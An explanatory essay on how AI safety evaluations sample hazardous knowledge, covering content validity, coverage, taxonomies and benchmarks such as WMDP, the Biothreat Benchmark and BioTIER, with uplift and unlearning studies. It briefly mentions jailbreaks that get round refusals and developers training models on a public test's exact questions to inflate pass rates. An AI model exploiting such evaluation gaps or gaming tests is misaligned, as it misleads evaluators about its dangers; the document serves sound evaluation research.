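# What a safety evaluation covers when it samples from a body of hazardous knowledge

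## What does it mean for a safety test to cover a dangerous subject?

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things an AI model knows or can do, or whether it refuses to help someone who wants to do something dangerous. Both the companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and outside evaluators run these tests, in subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A test usually has a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and the subject contains far more that could be asked. Readers who conclude from the result that a model "lacks dangerous biology knowledge", as they often do, are therefore inferring from the questions in the test to all the others. School exams also cover only a small part of what a pupil should have learned, and much of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from educational testing.

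### Capability tests and refusal tests

A capability test measures whether the model has dangerous knowledge or skill. The evaluator asks questions with known answers, and the reassuring result is a wrong answer. A refusal test measures behaviour. The evaluator sends requests that a responsible assistant would turn down, and the reassuring result is a refusal. In either test, a "pass" is the reassuring result on one question, and the pass rate is the share of questions the model passes. For capability tests this reverses the school convention, so a model that gets 30% of the questions right has a pass rate of 70%.

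The two kinds of test can give sharply different results for the same model. A model may refuse every question about a pathogen but still be able to answer them all correctly, and a user can extract those answers with wording that gets round the refusal (a "jailbreak"). Another model may answer every question but get the science wrong. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue for reporting capability and behavioural robustness separately rather than merging them into a single safety score. They also point out that jailbreak success varies with the number of attempts, the grader and the defences in place, so a refusal pass rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured.

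A model can also pass for the wrong reason. In a capability test, a model that knows the answer may refuse to give it, or give it in a form that the grading program cannot read, and a careless evaluator will count both as ignorance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 21.1% require output formats that can themselves be hard for models. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty, meaning that something other than the subject makes the question hard. It gives an able pupil an unfairly low mark in school, and in a capability test it makes a capable model look safe. Guessing distorts the result in the other direction, because a model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right, so its pass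 rate, the share it gets wrong, will be only about 75%.

### From the sample back to the domain

The target domain is everything the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, for example all the knowledge that would help someone attack a power grid. The sampling frame is the list or generator from which the evaluator draws questions, such as a bank of 5,000 questions written by specialists or a program that turns database entries into questions. The sample is the set of questions the model faces. The estimate is the resulting number, usually a pass rate. To get from the estimate to a claim about the domain, the evaluator has to reason back through the sample and the frame, and any of these steps can fail.

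Sometimes nobody has defined the domain's boundaries. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reports that the concepts they are meant to measure are often underspecified, and it urges developers to document scope and boundaries. If an evaluator has not decided whether "cybersecurity" includes tricking an employee over the telephone, no one can tell whether the questions represent the domain.

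The frame may also leave out part of the domain, and a bigger sample can't include what the frame omits. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for benchmark questions and found far fewer relevant questions for "programming in Go" than for "programming in Python". A score labelled "programming" may therefore mostly measure performance in Python. Bean and colleagues give the subtler example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is poor evidence about problems with large numbers.

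The educational theorist Michael Kane described this gap by separating an exam's target domain from a narrower "universe of generalisation" inside it, according to *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, an article from Cambridge Assessment. This universe consists of the tasks that the exam might reasonably have included, given its syllabus. A sampling frame plays much the same role in a safety evaluation.

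Then there is the step from frame to sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions that together justify treating a score as an estimate of performance on unseen questions of the same kind:

- the test questions are independent of the model, so that, for example, the developer has not trained the model on them;
- the questions are independent draws from one and the same distribution;
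- there are enough of them for the precision that the conclusion needs.

Freiesleben and Zezulka allow weaker versions of all three conditions, and a random sample from an underlying population can take the place of independent draws. The training condition matters for safety tests because a developer who trains a model to refuse, or to forget, exactly the questions in a public test will raise its pass rate and may change little else. Even when all three conditions hold, they support conclusions only about questions like those in the frame. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat extending those conclusions to related problems as a separate "extrapolation inference" that needs its own evidence.

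### Content validity

A test is content-valid when its questions represent the domain it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl gave a classic statement of this idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They wrote that a tester establishes content validity by showing that the items are "a sample of a universe in which the investigator is interested". Ordinarily the tester defines a universe of items and then samples systematically within it. Cronbach and Meehl added that the people concerned must accept this universe as the definition of what the test measures. Where no universe is acceptable, as with a trait like anxiety, the tester needs construct validity, which depends on how scores relate to other measurements and to a theory of the trait.

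That condition is a problem for tests of dangerous knowledge. Even if an evaluator sampled perfectly from everything in the textbooks, a critic who thinks the real obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill would be right to reject the result as a measure of danger.

In *The Meaning of Content Validity*, Fitzpatrick found specialists using "content validity" for at least six different things, from the sampling of test content to the technical quality of single items, and recommended dropping the term. Her main objection was that experts who judge whether questions represent a domain are studying the questions, whereas validity concerns what the scores mean. She preferred to call their judgement "content representativeness", but still thought it mattered. She argued that if an algebra test represents textbook problems on linear algebra and logarithms but none on trigonometry, there is less basis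 for reading the total score as overall skill in elementary algebra. The score would still support a claim about linear algebra and logarithms.

Messick argued in 1995 that validity is "not a property of the test" but of the meaning people give to its scores. The same scores can support a modest interpretation but not an ambitious one. Kane (1990) had already turned this idea into a working method in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. He proposed that testers write out every inference and assumption that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision, then look for evidence on the weakest of these. Without this step, he warned, people tend to collect whatever evidence is convenient.

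Applied to a safety evaluation, the method shows how quickly the number of assumptions grows as the conclusion gets stronger. "The model got 95% of these questions wrong" requires little beyond correct grading. "The model lacks hazardous knowledge of biology" also requires that wrong answers reflect ignorance, that the sample represents the frame, and that the frame represents the domain. "The model is safe to release" depends on still more assumptions, including what people could do with what the model does know and how bad the outcomes could be. It therefore makes little sense to call a hazard benchmark valid or invalid without stating the conclusion it is meant to support.

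### Three senses of coverage

Messick noticed that testers can choose "representative" tasks by what people actually do in a field or by what distinguishes an expert in it. These two methods usually lead to different tasks. "Coverage" is similarly ambiguous, and with dangerous subjects it is useful to separate three meanings.

Topic coverage is the share of the domain's listed topics that the test samples. Probability coverage is the share of the questions expected in use that fall within those sampled topics. If 40% of expected questions are about tyres, sampling tyres adds 40 percentage points. Pathway coverage is the share of routes to serious harm for which the test examines at least one step that the route needs to succeed.

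Suppose, for example, that a regulator fears AI models will help people repair wrecked bicycles, so the harm is a rideable bicycle. An evaluator lists 20 topics in bicycle repair and writes ten questions on each of 18 of them, leaving out tyres and brake adjustment as too elementary. Topic coverage is 18 out of 20, or 90%. But tyres make up 40% of the questions that people are likely to ask and brake adjustment another 15%, so probability coverage is only 45%. The evaluator also lists eight routes for repairing a wreck. Most of the 180 questions concern part names, thread standards and the history of gears, and only two of the eight routes depend on a job that any question deals with, so pathway coverage is 25%.

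A colleague writes a much shorter test. All 30 questions are about fitting a tyre so that it holds air, which is necessary on every route.

| Invented test | Topic coverage | Probability coverage | Pathway coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 questions on 18 topics | 90% | 45% | 25% |
| 30 questions on tyres | 5% | 40% | 100% |

A model that knows everything about tyres and nothing else would pass every question on the long test and none on the short one. It would pass 60% of all the questions that people are likely to ask. The long test could not have shown this, because a perfect result on topics that make up 45% of use is compatible with any overall pass rate from 45% to 100%.

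Kinds of coverage other than pathway coverage are also worth having. The tyre expert fails the short test completely, yet it cannot take anyone from wreck to rideable bicycle because it cannot help with the other jobs on each route. Testing a necessary step is most useful for reassurance, because a model that doesn't know the step cannot guide a person along the whole route. That reassurance disappears when the person can learn the step from a library book or a friend. The important measure is then uplift, the amount by which the model improves a person's ability beyond what other sources already offer. The 100% figure is also a share of only the eight routes that somebody thought of.

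Topic coverage also has a weakness, because it depends on how finely the evaluator divides the subject. If the evaluator had split tyres into five topics, the same 180 questions would have covered 18 topics out of 24, or 75%. Topic coverage is still good for finding plain omissions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a mapping of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight.

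### Random, stratified and expert-chosen questions

In a simple random sample, every question in the frame has the same chance of selection, which justifies calculating a margin of error. If the model passes a share $p$ of $n$ questions, the usual 95% margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so a pass rate of 90% on 180 random questions has a margin of roughly 4.4 percentage points either way. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn from the frame, not for anything the frame omits.

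For a stratified sample, the evaluator divides the frame into parts, or strata, and then draws at random within each. Evaluators can also state a margin of error for this kind of sample if they weight each stratum by its share of the domain. Suppose the bicycle evaluator restores the two missing topics and draws nine questions at random from each of the 20. The tyre expert now passes 171 of 180, a plain average of 95%. Weighting the topics by expected use lowers the figure to 60%, and reporting the strata separately shows a pass rate of zero on tyres. Messick similarly worried that a total score on a mathematics placement test would let good performance on some skills make up for poor performance on others.

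Most AI benchmarks use neither procedure. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 7.0% relied on random sampling alone, while more than half relied at least partly on "targeted" sampling, in which researchers define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. The formula above assumes that the questions were selected by chance, so the number it gives for a hand-picked test can be wrong. If all the experts learned from the same textbook, they may all miss the same things, and the size and direction of the resulting error can't be determined from the scores. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore asks researchers who sample this way to discuss how it affects the generality of their conclusions.

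An expert-chosen set of questions still supports a narrower margin of error, one that covers only the model's performance on those questions. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so repeated runs show how precisely the evaluator has measured that performance. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats this as the right target for auditing a fixed bank of items, and a population of tasks as the target when the items stand in for something larger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's *New Report* announcement explains the report's terms, which are "benchmark accuracy" for the fixed questions and "generalized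 accuracy" for the wider universe of similar ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for the choice of questions, and some pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy did not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. The wider interval still assumes that the questions were drawn from that universe, which may not hold if specialists simply wrote the ones that occurred to them.

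Expert choice still has advantages. One correct and detailed answer about a decisive step is enough to prove that the model knows it. Random sampling can miss such a step. If a step accounts for one question in 200, a random draw of 180 questions has about a 40% chance of leaving it out. Evaluators can combine the two methods by having experts draw up the frame, define the strata and mark the decisive steps, and then picking questions at random within each stratum. The margin of error then covers the random selection, while the experts' choices need an argument of Kane's kind. The combined design also requires someone to be able to break the subject into pieces and list them, because without that list there is no frame.

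## Can hazardous knowledge be divided into separate units?

To draw up such a list, an evaluator must first choose a knowledge unit, the smallest piece into which to divide the subject for testing. Biology and computer security have no ready-made units, but dividing them is practical because it lets evaluators record which parts they have tested and lets others test the same parts again. A surveyor lays a grid over a field for the same reason.

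### What an evaluator gains from units

If a team of specialists questions a model freely for a week and finds nothing alarming, the result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much of the subject they covered. With a list of units, they can report what fraction of the listed units they tested. Outsiders can also check the test by disputing a unit or pointing out a missing one. The bicycle evaluator who left out tyres could see the gap only because she had listed 20 topics. A list also lets the evaluator repeat the test on next year's model, using the same units with fresh questions if the old ones have leaked into its training data.

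*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) argues for dividing hazardous knowledge into separate units in a test about bacterial weapons. The test ties every prompt to a task that an attacker might have to carry out, and every task to a broader stage of an attack. An evaluator can then trace a worrying answer to the task it would help with and add up the results for one stage or for all of them. If a new technology changes one stage, only that part of the test needs revision.

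### Facts, questions, tasks and skills

A fact is a single statement that is true or false, such as "the left pedal of a bicycle has a left-hand thread." Facts are easy to count and grade, and a knowledge graph stores them as links between named things. The model is given questions, however, and one fact can yield dozens of them. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, separate these two levels by using "item" for a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients, and "instance" for a particular equation of that type.

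A task is a job with an outcome, such as replacing a worn chain, and usually needs several facts in the right order. A skill is an ability that recurs across tasks, such as working out where a creak comes from. Skills can be listed, even if they sound vague. Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, assembled 3,196 of them from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations, along with experts' judgements of which skills depend on which others.

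The choice of unit can change the score substantially. Suppose ten bicycle jobs each require four facts, none shared between jobs, and a model knows 30 of the 40 facts. If a pass means that the model lacks the fact, its pass rate is 25%. Now suppose the evaluator counts questions instead, with three on each of 20 well-known facts, all of which the model knows, and one on each of the other 20. The model answers 70 of the 80 questions correctly, so its pass rate drops to 12.5%.

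When the units are tasks, the result depends on which jobs the ten missing facts belong to. If they all belong to three jobs, the model can still explain the other seven, and the pass rate is 30%. If each job lacks one fact, the model cannot explain any job completely, and the pass rate is 100%. Finally, the evaluator tests four skills on unusual bicycles that no manual describes. The model, which has memorized the manuals, shows only one.

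| Unit | Number of units | Pass rate of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 80 | 12.5% |
| Fact | 40 | 25% |
| Task, missing facts bunched in three jobs | 10 | 30% |
| Skill | 4 | 75% |
| Task, one missing fact in every job | 10 | 100% |

None of these figures is wrong, but a pass rate means little until the evaluator says what unit it counts. The regulator who is worried about rideable bicycles should care most about the task figures, which can't be worked out from the fact score.

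### Harm comes from combinations

Ackerman and colleagues use this gap between facts and tasks to criticise earlier biological benchmarks, which they describe as thousands of disparate questions. They imagine a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions but correctly answers the other 25%, which together give fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. The model's safety pass rate would be a reassuring 75%, and the evaluation might understate the danger.

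The percentages are illustrative, and how often such a case arises depends on how knowledge is distributed. If a model could supply a random quarter of the bicycle facts, it could supply all four facts for a given job only about once in 256 jobs, since $0.25^4 = 1/256$. The danger comes from clustering, because a model trained on one good manual may be able to supply every fact about one job and few about the others. Text about practical procedures tends to keep the steps together, which makes such clustering more likely.

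Ackerman and colleagues also warn that questions can overlap. Ten or twenty prompts may all depend on one piece of knowledge, so a model that acquires it will seem to have improved enormously. This overlap can make a score too high if the model knows the shared piece, or too low if it doesn't.

They propose keeping the units but grouping them. In their example, two models face 100 questions in ten groups, each of which measures a different aspect of risk. One model answers 40 questions correctly, four in each group. The other answers 50 correctly, all of them in five groups. The second model's higher total makes it look more dangerous, but the groups it failed may include those that measure potential damage or uplift. Grouping also works for tasks. An evaluator who groups questions by job can see when a model with a low total has answered every question for one job. The framework's experts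 also marked each task as essential to an attack or only helpful, so an evaluator can check whether a model's correct answers cover all the essential tasks.

Grouping answers the objection for combinations within a group, but it cannot reveal combinations across groups that no expert foresaw. A model that knows the parts may also be unable to combine them. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) tested models on simply worded questions that require covering a bounded set of knowledge and reasoning over it, and found failures that missing knowledge alone could not explain. A test of separate facts may therefore overstate what a model can do by itself. A model's difficulty combining facts is less reassuring when a capable person can collect them from the model and combine them.

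### Some knowledge depends on other knowledge

Counting units as if they were separate also ignores the order in which people learn. Someone who can patch an inner tube can almost certainly take the tyre off. Knowledge space theory, which Doignon and Falmagne introduced in 1985, expresses this mathematically. It starts with a domain $Q$, the set of all items in a subject. A person's knowledge state $K$ is the subset of $Q$ that the person has mastered. If item $a$ is a prerequisite of $b$, any state that contains $b$ must also contain $a$, which rules out many subsets.

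A set of four bicycle repair items (removing a wheel, removing a tyre, patching a tube and adjusting a brake) has $2^4 = 16$ subsets, but only eight are feasible, meaning that a person could have mastered exactly those items. Patching a tube requires removing the tyre, which requires removing the wheel, so a person can have mastered none of these three, only wheel removal, wheel and tyre removal, or all three. Brake adjustment is independent of them, so including it doubles the four possibilities to eight. Doignon and Falmagne give a real example with ten items from beginning algebra, where only 34 of the 1,024 subsets are feasible.

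The theory uses this dependence to shorten the test. A computer program starts with a probability for every feasible state. It selects an item that the student has a nearly 50% chance of getting right, or as close to that as possible, then raises the probability of the states that fit the answer, and repeats. The full algebra domain may contain 650 items and many millions of states, but the program needs only about 25 to 35 questions to identify one state. Millions of students have used ALEKS, a teaching system built on this method. If hazardous knowledge had a known structure of the same kind, a short test could support conclusions about hundreds of units that it didn't include.

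Finding that structure is the hard part. The researchers build one by asking experts whether a student who has failed a given set of items would also fail another. A domain of $m$ items has $m(2^{m-1}-1)$ such questions, or 5,110 for ten items, though the answers to most follow from earlier ones. Experts answer reliably when the set contains a single item, but for larger sets Doignon and Falmagne recommend estimating the answers from a very large collection of students' results. Schools produce such records for algebra, but nobody has them for people learning to make weapons.

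Even a correct account of which skills people need to learn before others might not apply to a language model. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, compared eight models with more than 18,000 students on 4,118 school mathematics questions. They took the prerequisites from New York State's mathematics standards and checked, for each correct answer, whether the same student or model had also answered all the prerequisite questions correctly. This was true of 72.7% of the students' correct answers and 48.2% of the best model's, even though that model answered 92.5% of all questions correctly and the students answered 79.6%.

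That comparison is strict, because a question had about 16 prerequisites on average and a mistake on any one of them counts as a violation. On a more lenient measure, the average share of prerequisites answered correctly, the best model scored 92.5% and the students 94.2%. Cui and colleagues also used an AI model to label the questions with concepts. It was right in 79.3% of the cases they checked by hand, but the gap on the checked questions was about as large. Prerequisites do seem to matter while a model is learning. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that adding prerequisite material to training improved models' ability to draw inferences from new documents.

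It is still too risky for a safety evaluator to infer a model's answer to one question from its answer to another. A novice who cannot remove a tyre probably cannot patch the tube, so an examiner can skip the question about patching. But a model may fail the elementary question and answer the advanced one, so an evaluator has to test a decisive step directly even when the model has failed every step leading up to it.

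### Know-how that resists writing

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by practice or by watching others and cannot easily write down. A bicycle mechanic, for example, judges the tension of a spoke by the note it makes when plucked. If much of the difficulty of a dangerous project lies in tacit knowledge, a written test covers only the easier part, and a model that answers every question correctly may still be of little use to a beginner.

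Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually direct test of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

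Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was well within chance ($P = 0.759$). Several secondary results favored the model group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps are not independent, since a lead at an early step carries over to later ones. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could plausibly be anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

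So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The null result doesn't rule out either effect, and it is weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026.

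Access to models has a much clearer effect on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that it raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast is consistent with the idea that laboratory success takes more than written answers. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique that text cannot.

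Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND. They argue that models can put into words what makes a technical project succeed, and that assessments which count on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their evidence comes from past cases and conversations with three models from 2024. It concerns the quality of written guidance, whereas the trial measured what beginners did with such guidance.

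Some details of the trial still support Brent and McKelvey. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. The model group struggled to assemble DNA, a task for which the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Those were errors of explicit knowledge that a written question could have caught. Tacit knowledge therefore limits what a written test can cover, but that is not a good reason to avoid dividing up the rest. Brent and McKelvey favour benchmarks that follow the structure of tasks. An evaluator can build such a benchmark and state separately which hand skills it leaves out.

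### Where the domain ends

Dividing hazardous knowledge into units requires separating it from harmless knowledge as well as separating the units from each other. A doctor needs to know how a pathogen evades the immune system to treat patients, and someone with bad intentions could use the same fact. Such knowledge ranges gradually from harmless to dangerous, so two careful experts may draw the line in different places.

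Research on unlearning, which means training a model to lose specified knowledge, shows how much safe knowledge is closely related to hazardous knowledge. Researchers usually use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, to check that unlearning has worked, and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, to check that the model hasn't lost anything else. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, added 100 safe "boundary" questions in biology and another 100 in cybersecurity. These expert-level questions cover the same 25 categories as the hazardous ones in each field, but ask about topics such as mechanisms and diagnosis.

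Diamant and colleagues tried five unlearning methods on two models. In biology, accuracy on the boundary questions ended between 26% and 67% in all ten cases, where guessing would give about 25%. In one of these cases, a small model's accuracy on the boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.7% to 57.6%. The combination of method and model that kept the most safe knowledge also kept the most hazardous knowledge.

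These results may reflect imprecise methods more than the nature of biology. Both models are small, and a more precise method might do less damage near the boundary. An AI model also wrote the boundary questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. Without the boundary questions, however, the damage would have gone almost unnoticed. Evaluators can likewise test the edge of a hazard by including safe neighbouring questions as a separate stratum, or by grading questions by degree of danger and reporting each grade. A gradual boundary means there is no single correct pass rate for "hazardous biology", but readers can use these separate results to calculate the rate for wherever they would draw the line.

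### Separating dangerous knowledge from general ability

A model might also do dangerous things without having learned anything specifically dangerous, because it can work them out. The Chinese company Moonshot provided some evidence of this in October 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model still solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

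Removing the attack material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. That training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points with the attack material and still raised it by 47.7 without it. About five-sixths of the improvement in hacking therefore did not need the material Moonshot removed.

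General skill is one plausible source of the remainder. A program that is good at reading code and spotting mistakes, and that keeps trying, will find flaws even without training on attacks. But the filter may also have missed relevant material, and it could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Comparing the two versions' scores on ordinary coding, and on each kind of flaw separately, would help to distinguish these explanations. The fall of 9.5 points also does not show that the release is much safer. Constantin gives a score of 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, so an attacker who wanted the lost ability could have used that model instead.

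Kimi K3's results are evidence that hacking skill does not simply follow from general ability. The model did well on general benchmarks, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured its score at only 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2%, and suggests that Kimi K3's training on other models' outputs may explain the gap. Dangerous ability thus appears to be partly separable from general ability. How separable it is depends on the training and probably on the subject, because a programmer can often deduce a flaw from the code, but nobody can deduce an arbitrary measurement that had to be made in a laboratory.

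This difference affects which unit an evaluator should choose. The evaluator can reasonably sample from a list of facts when the model must have learned the answer. But a model that can work out the answer may complete the task without knowing any fact on the list, so the evaluator has to test it on the task itself.

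## What do expert taxonomies include, and what do they reveal?

Evaluators usually list the parts of a dangerous subject in a taxonomy, a hierarchy of categories that experts draw up or take from regulations. They split broad categories into narrower ones and write questions for the narrowest. A mechanic might split bicycle repair into wheels, brakes and steering, split wheels into tyres, spokes and hubs, and write ten questions about each. Her readers can then see how a model did on spokes, but not on a part that she forgot or included only under a broader heading.

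### WMDP, the starting point

Researchers usually compare newer tests with WMDP, a multiple-choice set from 2024 that they also use to check unlearning. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,668 questions in WMDP's three fields (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity), and Ackerman and colleagues count 1,273 in biology alone.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SOSBENCH*, object that WMDP's questions are harmless in themselves, so evaluators cannot use them to test directly whether a model refuses dangerous requests. It is also hard to infer from a score how dangerous a model is. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, while studies from 2024 found that people using various AI models did not do significantly better than people who had only the internet.

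The AI research group Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' practices in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that models had quickly reached top scores on the publicly described biology benchmarks, but that the implications for real risk were unclear. When every new model gets a nearly perfect score, a test no longer distinguishes between them. Some evaluators have therefore turned to questions closer to what an attacker would do or ask.

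### From nine categories to 1,010 prompts

The Biothreat Benchmark, the test about bacterial weapons in which every prompt belongs to an attacker's task, is a well-documented example of a test built from a taxonomy. Its builders first sketched the stages of an attack, from deciding to seek a weapon to avoiding detection. Ten biosecurity experts with backgrounds in government, universities and policy institutes then looked for missing or misconceived parts. The resulting taxonomy has nine categories divided into 27 elements.

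The same ten experts listed the tasks in each element. Ackerman and colleagues asked them to leave out anything common to all terrorism and to choose tasks that would change little for at least five years. After the team merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.

Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote the queries, which are questions that an attacker might need to answer to complete a task. The non-experts, mostly graduate students with little or no technical background in biology, took part because many real attackers would also be beginners and ask beginners' questions. At least three people worked on each task, and five on the tasks where AI help seemed likely to matter most.

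| Step | Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of an attack | Research team and ten experts | 9 categories, 27 elements |
| Tasks | The same ten experts | 117 |
| Raw queries | Seven experts and eight non-experts | 2,991 |
| Usable queries | Researchers, by filtering | 1,361 |
| Candidate prompts | Prompt writers, role-players and a search of older benchmarks | Over 7,000 |
| Final prompts | Researchers, by filtering | 1,010 |

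The researchers discarded or set aside more than half of the raw queries. They dropped queries that nobody could understand or that anyone could easily answer without AI, and merged those that meant the same thing. They set aside questions about terrorism in general for other tests, along with some items so specific that they already looked like finished prompts.

A prompt is the exact wording that an evaluator sends to a model, and one query can produce several prompts. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts in three ways: people wrote prompts online, others played attackers, and the team searched existing benchmarks. The team then removed duplicates, checked quality and tested for uplift, which left 1,010 prompts. For the uplift test, researchers tried to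 answer each candidate with ordinary search tools and kept it only if the search went badly, for example because the information did not seem to be online, the question needed analysis as well as searching, the search would have taken hours, or it turned up a wrong answer.

Each filter changed what the final score measures. The team started with the questions an attacker would ask and ended with questions about bacterial weapons that search tools answered poorly in 2025. That selection makes sense for measuring uplift, but a pass rate on these prompts does not estimate how often the model would help with an attacker's questions as they come up, because many of those would be general or easy. Setting the general questions aside is also hard to reconcile with one of the team's own criticisms of earlier tests, that they neglect the parts of an attack that are not strictly biological. An evaluator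 who ran only this benchmark might miss, for example, that a model is a great help with covert communication.

The 1,361 usable queries are spread unevenly across the nine categories. The smallest category has 30 and the largest 279, and two categories hold 40% of the total. Most of this unevenness comes from the number of tasks, since those two categories have 44 of the 117 tasks and the smallest has five. The number of queries per task also varies, from six in one category to almost 17 in another. A plain average over queries would therefore give more weight to categories for which the experts thought of more tasks and the writers wrote more questions. Neither the number of tasks nor the number of questions measures how likely a category is to matter in an attack, or how much damage would follow.

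### What the pilot found

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested the finished prompts on one model that anyone can download, which they do not name because it refused so little. They had deliberately lowered its refusals to get plenty of answers to grade, and it refused only 8.1% of the prompts. The pilot is therefore mainly evidence about what the model could produce, and much weaker evidence about what it would produce for an ordinary user.

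Fifteen experts rated the model's answers on ten-point scales, giving average scores of 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger to the public. Many answers were correct but lacked the detail needed to act on them. The researchers found that 10.0% of answers met their lower threshold of six points on all three scales, and 1.0% met their higher threshold of eight. They concluded that the model posed a relatively low biological risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ by the stricter standard and A− by the more lenient one.

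Those grades are less reassuring than they sound. On a score that combines all the ratings, 124 answers exceeded the lower threshold, but the model still received an A for that measure because, in the pilot, an A was given even when as many as 19.4% of answers exceeded it. An attacker would care more about those 124 answers, and whether they fit together, than about the other nine-tenths. Ackerman and colleagues do advise developers to examine the answers above the threshold one by one.

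The published figures also conflict. The paper reports 942 graded answers, but if 124 answers make up 10.1%, the total must be about 1,228, which also fits the percentages for the separate categories. A more serious conflict concerns the share of answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, a measure intended as an upper bound on risk. At the lower threshold, this share is 47.6% overall but ranges from 75.9% to 94.4% across the nine categories. An overall share cannot be lower than the share in every category. This matters for the verdict because the overall grade is an average that includes this measure, which earned a C on the overall figure but an F in every category.

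The share of answers that were dangerous, accurate and complete ranged from zero to 16.0% across the categories. The researchers saw no drastic differences between categories and advised the developer to improve safeguards in all of them. However, the smallest categories had too few answers to rule out a moderate weakness.

### BioTIER, a taxonomy of topics

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a much clearer example of an uneven result in July 2026. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a refusal test that divides biology by topic and degree of danger, where the Biothreat Benchmark follows the stages of an attack. Its 542 prompts form three sets:

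- 249 prompts ask for the most dangerous material, which a model should refuse to give to the general public and even to most scientists;
- 149 concern research with legitimate uses and serious potential for misuse, which a model should refuse for the general public but could answer for verified scientists;
- 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them.

Each set contains themes, and each theme contains narrower categories of methods or knowledge. The 398 prompts that a model should refuse fall into 29 themes of five to 32 prompts each. The harmless set has 24 themes of six prompts each, ten of them deliberately close to the dangerous material.

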